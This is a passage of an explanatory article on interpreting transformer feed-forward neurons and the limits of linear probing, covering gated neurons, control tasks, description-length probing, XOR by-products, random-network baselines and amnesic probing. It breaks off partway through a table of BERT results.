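# Interpreting feed-forward neurons in transformers and the limits of linear probing

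## What are feed-forward neurons and linear probes?

Most of the parameters in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, are in its feed-forward layers. Each of these layers contains thousands of hidden units called neurons, and each neuron produces one number for every piece of text the model processes. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks reach their outputs, want to know what these numbers represent. One of their oldest tools is the linear probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers inside the network to predict some property of the text, such as whether a verb is in the past tense. Probes take little compute and often succeed, but it is much less clear what their success reveals about the network. Explaining why requires some of the arithmetic of the layers.

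### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

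The layers are grouped into blocks, each with two halves. The attention half moves information between positions, for instance from a sentence's subject to the position where the model predicts its verb. The feed-forward half, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) puts the feed-forward share at about two thirds of all parameters, which follows from the usual matrix sizes. If the stream is d numbers wide, attention has four d × d matrices, or 4d² weights. A feed-forward layer whose hidden layer is four times as wide as the stream has two d × 4d matrices, or 8d² weights, which is two thirds of the block's 12d².

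Let x be the stream at one position, after a normalisation step that rescales it. In the plain form of the layer, neuron i has a vector of reading weights rᵢ and an output vector oᵢ, both as long as x. Its activation is

aᵢ = φ(rᵢ · x)

and the layer adds to the stream

a₁o₁ + a₂o₂ + … + aₙoₙ.

The dot product rᵢ · x multiplies matching entries and adds the products, so it is large when x points in the direction of the reading weights. The nonlinearity φ is a fixed function of one number. ReLU, the simplest common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU is a similar but smooth function. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the layer as the same sum over neurons. Some researchers interpret this sum as a lookup in a memory of keys and values.

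*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which a ReLU neuron with reading weights (0.34, −0.02, 1.01) receives the input (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which sum to an activation of 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has weights (−3.33, −4.50, −0.92). Its dot product with the input is about −3, which ReLU turns into 0, so it adds nothing to the stream on this input.

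### Gated neurons

Most current models use a different layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gave each neuron two vectors of reading weights instead of one and multiplied the two readings together. In the version he named SwiGLU, with gate weights gᵢ and linear weights uᵢ, the activation is

aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sum over output vectors stays the same. Swish (also called SiLU) is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28.

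A gated layer needs three matrices where the plain one needs two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. His test model had a stream 768 numbers wide, with 2,048 neurons per gated layer instead of 3,072. On a task of filling in missing stretches of text, the held-out log-perplexity (a measure of error) fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. He offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) nonetheless lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. Google's Gemma models use a variant, GEGLU, with GELU in place of Swish.

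The gate changes the values an activation can take. For example, a toy neuron might have gate weights g = (1, 0.5, 0), linear weights u = (0.5, 0, −1) and output vector o = (0, 1, −2). For the input (1, 2, −1), the gate reading is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and Swish(2) is about 1.76. The linear reading is 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. The activation is 1.76 × 1.5 ≈ 2.64, so the neuron adds 2.64 times its output vector to the stream. The table gives this input and two others.

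| Input x | g · x | Swish(g · x) | u · x | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, −1) | 2 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 2.64 | (0, 2.64, −5.28) |
| (1, 2, 1) | 2 | 1.76 | −0.5 | −0.88 | (0, −0.88, 1.76) |
| (−1, 0, 1) | −1 | −0.27 | −1.5 | 0.40 | (0, 0.40, −0.81) |

In the middle row, only the third entry of the input has changed. The gate is unchanged, but the linear reading is now negative, so the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output vector from the stream. A ReLU neuron can only add a positive multiple of its output vector or add nothing. In the bottom row, both readings are negative and their product is a small positive number, which is easy to overlook if one thinks of Swish as a rounded ReLU.

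A negative activation is thus a second way for the neuron to act, very different from being inactive. The sign is partly a convention. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that flipping the signs of both the linear weights and the output vector reverses the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign can be interpreted only together with the output vector.

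Real neurons often do this. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) recorded a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B over about 20 million tokens. Its gate reading was positive and its linear reading negative 67.7% of the time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it promotes the token "John" by adding the reverse of its output vector.

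### Why the neuron axes are special

A layer's activations form a vector in a space with one axis per neuron. Those axes may be meaningful, or a rotated set of axes might describe the layer equally well.

Individual neurons would have no meaning without a nonlinearity. To show why, Ferrando and colleagues consider a network that multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another. Inserting any rotation after the first matrix and the reverse rotation before the second changes the intermediate values but not the output, so no single intermediate value can be considered a unit of the computation.

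An elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on each entry separately, removes this freedom. Suppose two neurons have dot products of 1 and −1. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). In a gated layer, the entry-by-entry multiplication has the same effect. Researchers say that the activations have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out the neuron axes. This makes individual neurons more likely to mean something on their own, but doesn't guarantee it.

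The layer's output is another matter. Once the activations have multiplied their output vectors and the layer has summed the results, the sum is just a vector in the residual stream, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why its coordinates should be arbitrary. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust all those matrices to match, and have the same model with entirely different coordinates. (Some normalisation steps spoil the symmetry slightly.)

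Trained models do not fully fit this argument. In a model with 200 million parameters and a stream 1,280 numbers wide, Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values, which arbitrary axes should not produce. They then trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. They tentatively attribute the extreme values to the training algorithm, Adam, which rescales its updates weight by weight and so favours the axes in which the weights are stored. Training may therefore leave some traces in the stream's axes, but the model can perform as well without them.

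The distinction matters because papers have used "neuron" for the coordinates of both vectors. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work compared learned features, such as those of sparse autoencoders, with the coordinates of the layer's output. Each of those coordinates is a sum over all the layer's neurons, so poor results for them are weak evidence about the neurons themselves.

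### Linear probes

To build a probe, a researcher runs text through the network, saves a vector h of internal numbers for each example (the stream at some depth, or a layer's activations) and attaches a label to each example, such as "past tense" or "not past tense". The probe is then

p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and p is the predicted probability that the property holds. For more than two classes the formula becomes softmax(Wh + b), which gives one probability per class. Training adjusts only w and b, usually to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that punishes confident wrong answers most. The network itself stays frozen. The score that counts is accuracy on examples that the probe did not see in training, and if that is high, the property is decodable from h.

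In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their networks classified images, and their probes predicted the same set of classes as the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last.

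Alain and Bengio explain that improvement by distinguishing information from its form. A later layer cannot hold more information about the image than the earlier layers passed on to it, but it can hold that information in a form that is easier to use. For example, a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw bytes both contain enough information to identify the lion, but a person can do so quickly only from the photograph. A linear probe measures whether the information is in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. A neuron's reading weights could also pick it up in that form.

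Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists conclusions that people have drawn from a probe's high accuracy: that the representation is of good quality, that the information is readable or extractable, and sometimes that the probe has shown how the network does its task. Researchers usually hope to get from "a probe can predict the tense" to "the network has worked out the tense" to "the network relies on the tense when it picks the next word". *Linear* probes appeal partly because they have little capacity to work out the property alone, so it seems that they must be finding what the network itself made available. But Belinkov stresses that the network and the probe are trained separately. The probe's accuracy measures a correlation between h and the labels, and is calculated without using the network's own predictions.

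A linear probe and a neuron both take the dot product of their input with a vector of learned weights. The neuron's weights are learned when the network is trained, and its activation changes the residual stream, whereas the probe's weights are learned from a researcher's labels and its output doesn't affect the network.

### Polysemanticity, superposition and ablation

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous polysemantic neuron, one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, observe that which label fits a neuron can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

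Superposition is the leading hypothesis for explaining such neurons. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, a dot product with its own direction gives 1, and a dot product with either of the others gives −0.5. This −0.5 is interference, which a nonlinearity such as ReLU can remove. If two features are present at strength 1, the dot product with each one's direction gives only 0.5, so the scheme works best when features seldom occur together. Toy models in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles from the AI company Anthropic, developed superposition in training when features seldom occurred together. If the shared dimensions are neurons, each neuron takes part in several features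 and looks polysemantic. Researchers dispute whether this happens in the neurons of real language models. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the interference would be too great if it were everywhere.

Ablation means overwriting an activation and observing how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over some dataset. For the toy neuron above, zero ablation on the first input removes (0, 2.64, −5.28) from the stream, which changes the input to every later layer. Arora and colleagues note that zero ablation is simpler but can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Feucht and Bau describe a clear success from image models, in which researchers set a single unit that responded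 to snow to zero and the network's accuracy on the class "ski resort" dropped by 9 to 10%.

### Reading, computing and using

Suppose a model receives "The secretaries near the cars" and should continue with "have" rather than "has". A researcher trains a probe on the activations of a middle feed-forward layer, and the probe predicts almost perfectly whether the subject is singular or plural. This result shows only that the information can be read from the layer.

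A probe can find information in a layer's activations that the layer didn't compute. The activations are functions of the stream, so if an earlier layer has written there whether the subject is singular or plural, they may well reflect that information even when the layer computes something else. Finding out what the layer itself contributes requires comparing which inputs activate each neuron with what the neuron's output vector then adds to the stream.

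A third question is what the rest of the network does with that contribution, and ablation is the natural test. If "has" overtakes "have" when the researcher ablates certain neurons, the network was making causal use of them. If nothing changes, the neurons may still have computed the subject's number correctly, but later layers may not use their output or may get the same information from another part of the model.

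## Why can a probe succeed when the network has not computed the property?

A probe that can tell with 97% accuracy whether a subject is singular or plural does not show that the network computed this property. The probe may have learned the distinction itself, since it has thousands of adjustable weights. The labels may also be predictable from which words the text contains, and a layer of nonlinear units makes many properties readable as a side effect. A linear probe can also fail to detect information that is present in the network.

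### More dimensions than examples

A linear probe divides the space of activations in two with a flat boundary. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points such a boundary can reproduce. Take N points in d dimensions, in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), and label each of them 0 or 1. There are 2ᴺ ways to do this. A linear probe with a bias term can fit

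2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

of them without error, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For the four corners of a square, N is 4 and d is 2, so the probe can fit 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two it can't fit give opposite corners the same label. This is the exclusive-or pattern, XOR, which is true when exactly one of two things is true.

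When N is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2ᴺ, the total number of labellings, so the probe can fit all of them. On a layer with 4,096 activations, a linear probe can therefore fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples, even labels chosen by coin flips. At 8,194 examples it can fit exactly half of all labellings. The share falls sharply around that point, from about 98.5% at 8,000 examples to about 1% at 8,400 and fewer than one in 10⁷⁰ at 10,000.

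Many probing datasets are small enough for this to matter. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 168 combinations of layer and dataset (28 layers, six datasets) and found a flat boundary that made no errors on the training examples in 152 of them, or 90.5%. They treat the figure as a diagnostic because the fitting procedure often gave convergence warnings. Dataset size is also not the only cause, since real labels usually have some relation to the activations and are easier to separate than random labels. The Common dataset suggests how far accuracy can drop on held-out examples. Its training examples were separable in 24 of the 28 layers, but on held-out examples the tuned probes averaged only 69 to 74% across the layers of the six models tested.

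The first control is accuracy on held-out examples, which exposes simple memorisation because a probe that has memorised coin flips will get only about 50% on them. High held-out accuracy doesn't make the probe's direction trustworthy, though. If one boundary separates the training data, usually many others do too, and the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the fit has no finite solution. Gao and colleagues penalised large weights to give it one. They refitted each probe 20 times, dropping a random 20% of the data each time, and compared the directions. The typical cosine similarity (1 means identical directions) was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a preset one.

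Another option is to measure separability without training a probe. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, calculate how few random dimensions are enough to keep two classes separable. Their main dataset has 256 nested true-or-false expressions. By Cover's formula, random labels on 256 points need about 128 dimensions for an even chance of being separable, so a property that needs far fewer has some real structure. In the reasoning model Ministral 3 8B, the value of a sub-expression became most separable just before the model wrote it down. Separability then dropped, and rose again when the next step needed the value. A trained probe's accuracy stayed high long after the first peak, so high accuracy at a position is poor evidence that the model is working with the property there.

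### Probes that learn the task themselves

Testing a probe on held-out sentences can reveal that it has memorised its training sentences, but a probe can still pass by memorising the label for each word. Suppose the task is to label each word's part of speech. "Table" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can identify the word "table" in the activations can learn its tag from the researcher's labels. It will then be right about "table" in new sentences even if the network has no representation of nouns.

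*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. A control task has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task, but each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. For example, the word "table" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. No rule connects the tags, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives the paper's results for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags.

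| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes score about the same in the first column. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe gets 71% on random tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than the second (97.2 to 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help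 a probe that memorises.

The method assumes that success on the control task comes from the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.5% on random tags, making it the least selective of the probes compared by this measure, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that the representations may already contain the information the control task needs. They certainly encode each word's identity, which determines its random tag. Selectivity is therefore better understood as a comparison with one shortcut, memorising words, than as a general measure of how much the probe contributes.

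Which shortcut to test for depends on the task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will let the model recover the answer when copied into another run (patching). States at earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control. The average margin in AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, was 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

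### How strong should a probe be?

Hewitt and Liang got more selective probes by tuning the probe's size by hand. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead build a penalty for complicated probes into the score. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.015 bits at p = 0.99. Bob also needs the probe, so the method has to count the bits needed to convey it too.

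In the online version, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits per tag. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the data each time. The total message is short if the probe predicts well after training on little data. In the other version, the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, at a precision that depends on how much each weight matters.

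On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the variational code was 85 kilobits long for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. The online code was 96 and 515 kilobits long. On the lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the code was still much shorter for the real ones, at 163 kilobits against 267. Parts of speech follow regularities that a probe can learn from a fraction of the data, whereas it has to learn random tags word by word.

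Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the premise that a probe should be weak. They take the goal of probing to be estimating the mutual information between the representation R and the property T, meaning how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. Any probe's average loss on new data is at least H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) never overestimates the information R carries about the property, apart from sampling error. A better probe gives a closer estimate, so on this view the strongest available probe is always the one to use. Proponents of this view also object that control tasks are unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun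 or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible model of the task is "a pure memorizer".

A representation R is calculated from the text, so it can't contain more information about a property T than the text does. If one can reconstruct the text from R, then R contains exactly as much information about T as the text, whatever the network has done. A strong enough probe would then do as well on the raw text as on the last layer. Mutual information measures how much information about T is present, regardless of its form. But the form matters when we want to know what the network has worked out. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and its raw bytes, which contain the same information in different forms. A restricted probe or a description length is a better measure for this purpose, although either one requires a choice about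 which forms count as easy.

### By-products of a nonlinearity

A property can also be linearly readable, on new examples and with little effort, without being anything the network was computing. Let a and b be two features that are each 0 or 1, and let a layer contain two ReLU neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1),

where the −1 is a constant added before the nonlinearity.

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
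|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first neuron counts how many of the features are present, and the second is active only when both are. The last column is XOR. A linear probe on a and b can get at most three of the four rows right, but a probe on h₁ and h₂ with weights 1 and −2 gets all four. Neither neuron computes XOR, and the layer may serve only to detect when both features are present, such as the first name "Michael" and the surname "Jordan". The layer provides the nonlinearity, but the probe's training chose the weights 1 and −2, and no later part of the network has to use that combination.

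Something like this happens in real language models, as Marks (2024) found in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* after setting out to show that it didn't. He took statements about which country a city is in, some containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. A linear probe on the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. The model has no obvious use for this information. He got a similar result with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

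The probes worked on held-out statements, so the stream's high dimension can't alone explain the result. With about 3,000 statements and 5,120 dimensions, a probe could have fitted any labels on the training set. Marks then shuffled the model's weights and repeated the test. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but the probe for their XOR no longer beat 75%, the score for detecting that at least one of the two is present. Training had therefore helped make the XOR readable. In a small experiment in the replies, ten random ReLU layers did make XORs readable, but only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

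Marks thought XOR directions posed a serious problem for probing. A probe for a trained only on texts where b is 0 can't distinguish a from a XOR b, so it may put equal weight on both directions. On texts where b is 1, the XOR direction reverses and cancels the direction for a, and the probe fails. In practice, probes often still work after such changes. Marks's own probe for true statements, trained only on "Alice" statements, worked well on "Bob" ones. This is probably because XOR directions are weaker. "Alice" and "not" lay along two of the three directions in which the activations varied most, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

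The replies propose several mechanisms. In one, the network's computation of a changes slightly when b is present, because the two share attention heads and neurons, and in thousands of dimensions a small but systematic difference is enough for a probe. In another, shown in the table above, the machinery for computing one logical function of a and b also lets a probe read the others. Neither mechanism requires XOR to be useful to the model. Other replies suggest that it may be useful. If later layers often need logical combinations of features, training would favour computing many of them in advance, including some that never prove useful.

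The effect has limits. One reply reported that on a different model with Amazon reviews, probes got over 90% on the name and the sentiment but at most 75% on their XOR. A proof in the same thread shows that the strongest version of the claim, that a linear probe can read the XOR of any subset of features, is impossible for many features. With n features, the layer would need about 2^(n/2) dimensions, which for 25 features is already 5,793, more than LLaMA-2-13B has. A network can still make many pairwise XORs readable.

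### Networks that have learned nothing

A probe could still detect "Alice" and "not" in Marks's shuffled model, because even random weights give the same word the same starting vector every time. An untrained network is therefore a baseline that already contains information about the input's words. Its layers mix the words' vectors in arbitrary but consistent ways, and a probe can recover the label from the mixture whenever the label depends on vocabulary, as sentiment and topic largely do.

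*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) includes this baseline when comparing neurons with learned features. Its sparse-probing test trains a linear probe limited to a few units and scores the probe's accuracy on new texts.

| Model | Neurons of the trained model | Randomly initialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.827 | 0.798 |
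| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 0.876 | 0.837 |

Trained Gemma's score of 0.83 is only 0.03 higher than the random model's, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that a few neurons encode these properties. If guessing scores 0.5, the random model achieves about nine tenths of the trained model's improvement over guessing. The 0.03 difference is also small compared with the spread of about 0.16 that Ye and colleagues report for the trained model's scores.

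The test may be too easy to show whether the trained neurons hold much beyond vocabulary, since a random network can nearly solve it, which leaves little room for a trained one to do better. Truth was a harder property in Marks's data. A linear probe could read whether a statement was true from the trained model but not from the shuffled one, presumably because simple word counts don't give the answer.

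### What a linear probe misses

So far the probe has claimed too much. It can also claim too little. Suppose a network stores two properties of a text along a single axis, with these four values:

| Position on the axis | Mentions food | Mentions a country |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | no | no |
| −1 | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no |

The sign gives food and the magnitude gives country. A linear probe can therefore detect food, but any threshold along the axis misclassifies at least one of the four cases for country. If the four cases are equally common, logistic regression learns a weight of zero and predicts 50% for everything. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the network has discarded the information. The next layer could recover it with two ReLU neurons, because ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) is the magnitude of t. Networks can learn such a code. In a small text classifier built as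 a puzzle, a linear probe for country did no better than chance, while the square of the position on the food axis predicted country almost perfectly.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists less contrived examples from language models, in which features form shapes other than a straight line. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and three other models place the numbers they add on a spiral. A linear probe can still pick out one day on a circle, because a straight line can cut off a single point. But it can't find one direction that puts the days in order, since Sunday lies next to Monday.

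Sometimes a probe fails only because the researcher chose the wrong label. OthelloGPT is a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes could tell its black discs from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time, which looked like evidence for a nonlinear code. Accuracy rose to 99% when the labels were changed to "belongs to the player about to move" and "belongs to the opponent". An XOR-like rule relates the two sets of labels, because a disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. OthelloGPT had not made that combination linearly readable, in contrast to what Marks found with "Alice" and "not".

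A nonlinear probe can detect features that a linear probe misses. But when it succeeds where a linear probe fails, the network may encode the property nonlinearly, or the probe may have learned the task itself, which is the problem Hewitt and Liang measured. Nonlinear probes therefore need control tasks even more than linear probes do.

### Matching the control to the problem

Labels can also correlate with something else in the text. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model saw a text in training. If the unseen texts are all newer than the seen ones, the probe can separate them by topic and style. An earlier probe of this kind scored 69.8 on such a set, where guessing gives 50. It scored 54.0 and 51.9 on models deliberately trained on test items, where both groups of texts came from the same dataset.

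Braun's main control is a second classifier that uses only surface features of the text and has no access to the model. He credits the probe only with its improvement over this baseline, and refits the probe on shuffled labels to estimate how much improvement could arise by chance. The baseline is also an estimate, and ignoring its uncertainty can mislead. When Braun included that uncertainty, the p-value of his one apparently significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

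An easier safeguard is to hold out whole kinds of text rather than random examples. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, train probes for properties such as whether a character in a story acted intentionally. They train on seven types of scenario and test on an eighth, so learning the stock phrases of one scenario doesn't help a probe on the test. Random splits can also make scores too low. In Marks's shuffled model, some probes scored well below 50%, because in a small balanced dataset a word that appears more often with true statements in the training part must appear more often with false ones in the rest. The problem disappeared when he used 10,000 examples.

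| Problem | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More dimensions than examples | Held-out accuracy, more examples, a penalty on the weights | Whether the probe has memorised words |
| Probe learns the task | Control tasks, description length | Shortcuts other than the one tested |
| Label follows from vocabulary | The same probe on a randomly initialised network | Whether training produced the property for its own sake |
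| Label goes along with topic or style | A classifier on surface features, held-out types of text | Differences that nobody thought to measure |
| By-product of other computations | Changing the activations and observing the output | Which neurons computed the property |
| Information stored nonlinearly | A nonlinear probe with its own control task, or different labels | Forms that the chosen probe can't read |

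## Does a network use what a probe can read?

Even if a property is present in a layer and a linear probe can read it on new texts, this doesn't show which neurons carry the property or whether later layers use it. The probe's weights can be misleading about which neurons carry the property, even when the probe is perfect.

### Weights on neurons that carry no signal

Consider a layer with two neurons whose activations are

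x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise,

where the noise varies from text to text but is always the same in both neurons. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 5, the activations are 6 and 5. The best linear decoder is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, although the second neuron carries no signal. The decoder needs that neuron only to subtract the noise from the first.

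The example comes from brain imaging, where researchers often treat a decoder's weights as a map of the brain areas involved in a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn against this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their version, x₁ and x₂ are measurement channels such as electrodes, and the noise might be a heartbeat. In another of their examples, the uninformative channel gets the larger weight. Two conditions average 1.5 and −1.5 on channel 1, and both average 0 on channel 2, but the channels' random fluctuations are negatively correlated. The best decoder gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone.

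A decoder's weights generally have to both amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and one can't tell from a weight which it is doing. The size of a weight therefore doesn't show whether the unit carries the signal, and even its sign doesn't show whether the unit's activity rises or falls with the property.

Haufe and colleagues offer a correction for linear decoders. For a single probe, they multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. The result, which they call the activation pattern, is the covariance of each unit with the probe's output. In the two-neuron example, if signal and noise are uncorrelated, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly leaves out the second neuron. Weights and pattern agree only when the units are uncorrelated, which is unlikely in a feed-forward layer because all its neurons read the same stream.

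The pattern shows where the signal is, but not what the network does with it. A later neuron might itself read the two neurons with weights of 1 and −1. Ablating x₂ would then change the output, even though x₂ carries no signal. If later layers ignored both neurons, ablating either would change nothing, though the probe would work just as well.

### Information the task does not need

Networks often keep information that is useless for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) with natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, which left 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs. They made a similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. They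 then trained four sentence encoders, all simpler than transformers, on each restricted set and on an equally large sample of the full data.

Probes read the properties almost equally well in both cases. For the recurrent encoder that averages its states, accuracy on tense was 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on past-tense sentences only. Guessing would give 50%, and the largest drop across all 12 combinations of encoder and property was 2.6 points. The probes were small nonlinear networks, but they can't have succeeded by memorising words, because the test and training sentences used different target words.

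Much of this information came from the encoders' initial, pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense dropped to about 63% for the same encoder, again with little difference between the two kinds of training. They also built an artificial task, deciding whether two strings begin with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Training apparently did little to remove this information when a network had capacity to spare.

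This design works only when the researcher controls the training task. A language model is trained to predict text of every kind, and almost any property might be useful for that, so researchers have to change something inside the trained model to find out what it uses.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the property from the activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. They first train a linear probe for the property. If w is its direction, scaled to length 1, they replace each vector h with

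h − (w · h) w,

which leaves the probe nothing to read. Another probe can usually still find the property along a different direction, so they train a new one on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until no probe does more than one point better than always guessing the commonest label. The rest of the model then runs on the reduced vectors.

Removing many directions may damage a model regardless of what information they encode. One control therefore removes the same number of random directions. Another supplies the correct labels as extra inputs and retrains the output step, to test whether the loss of the property accounts for the damage.

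They tested BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides, by removing properties from its last layer. In the results below, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT was 94% accurate before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal (%) | Word accuracy after removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
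| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
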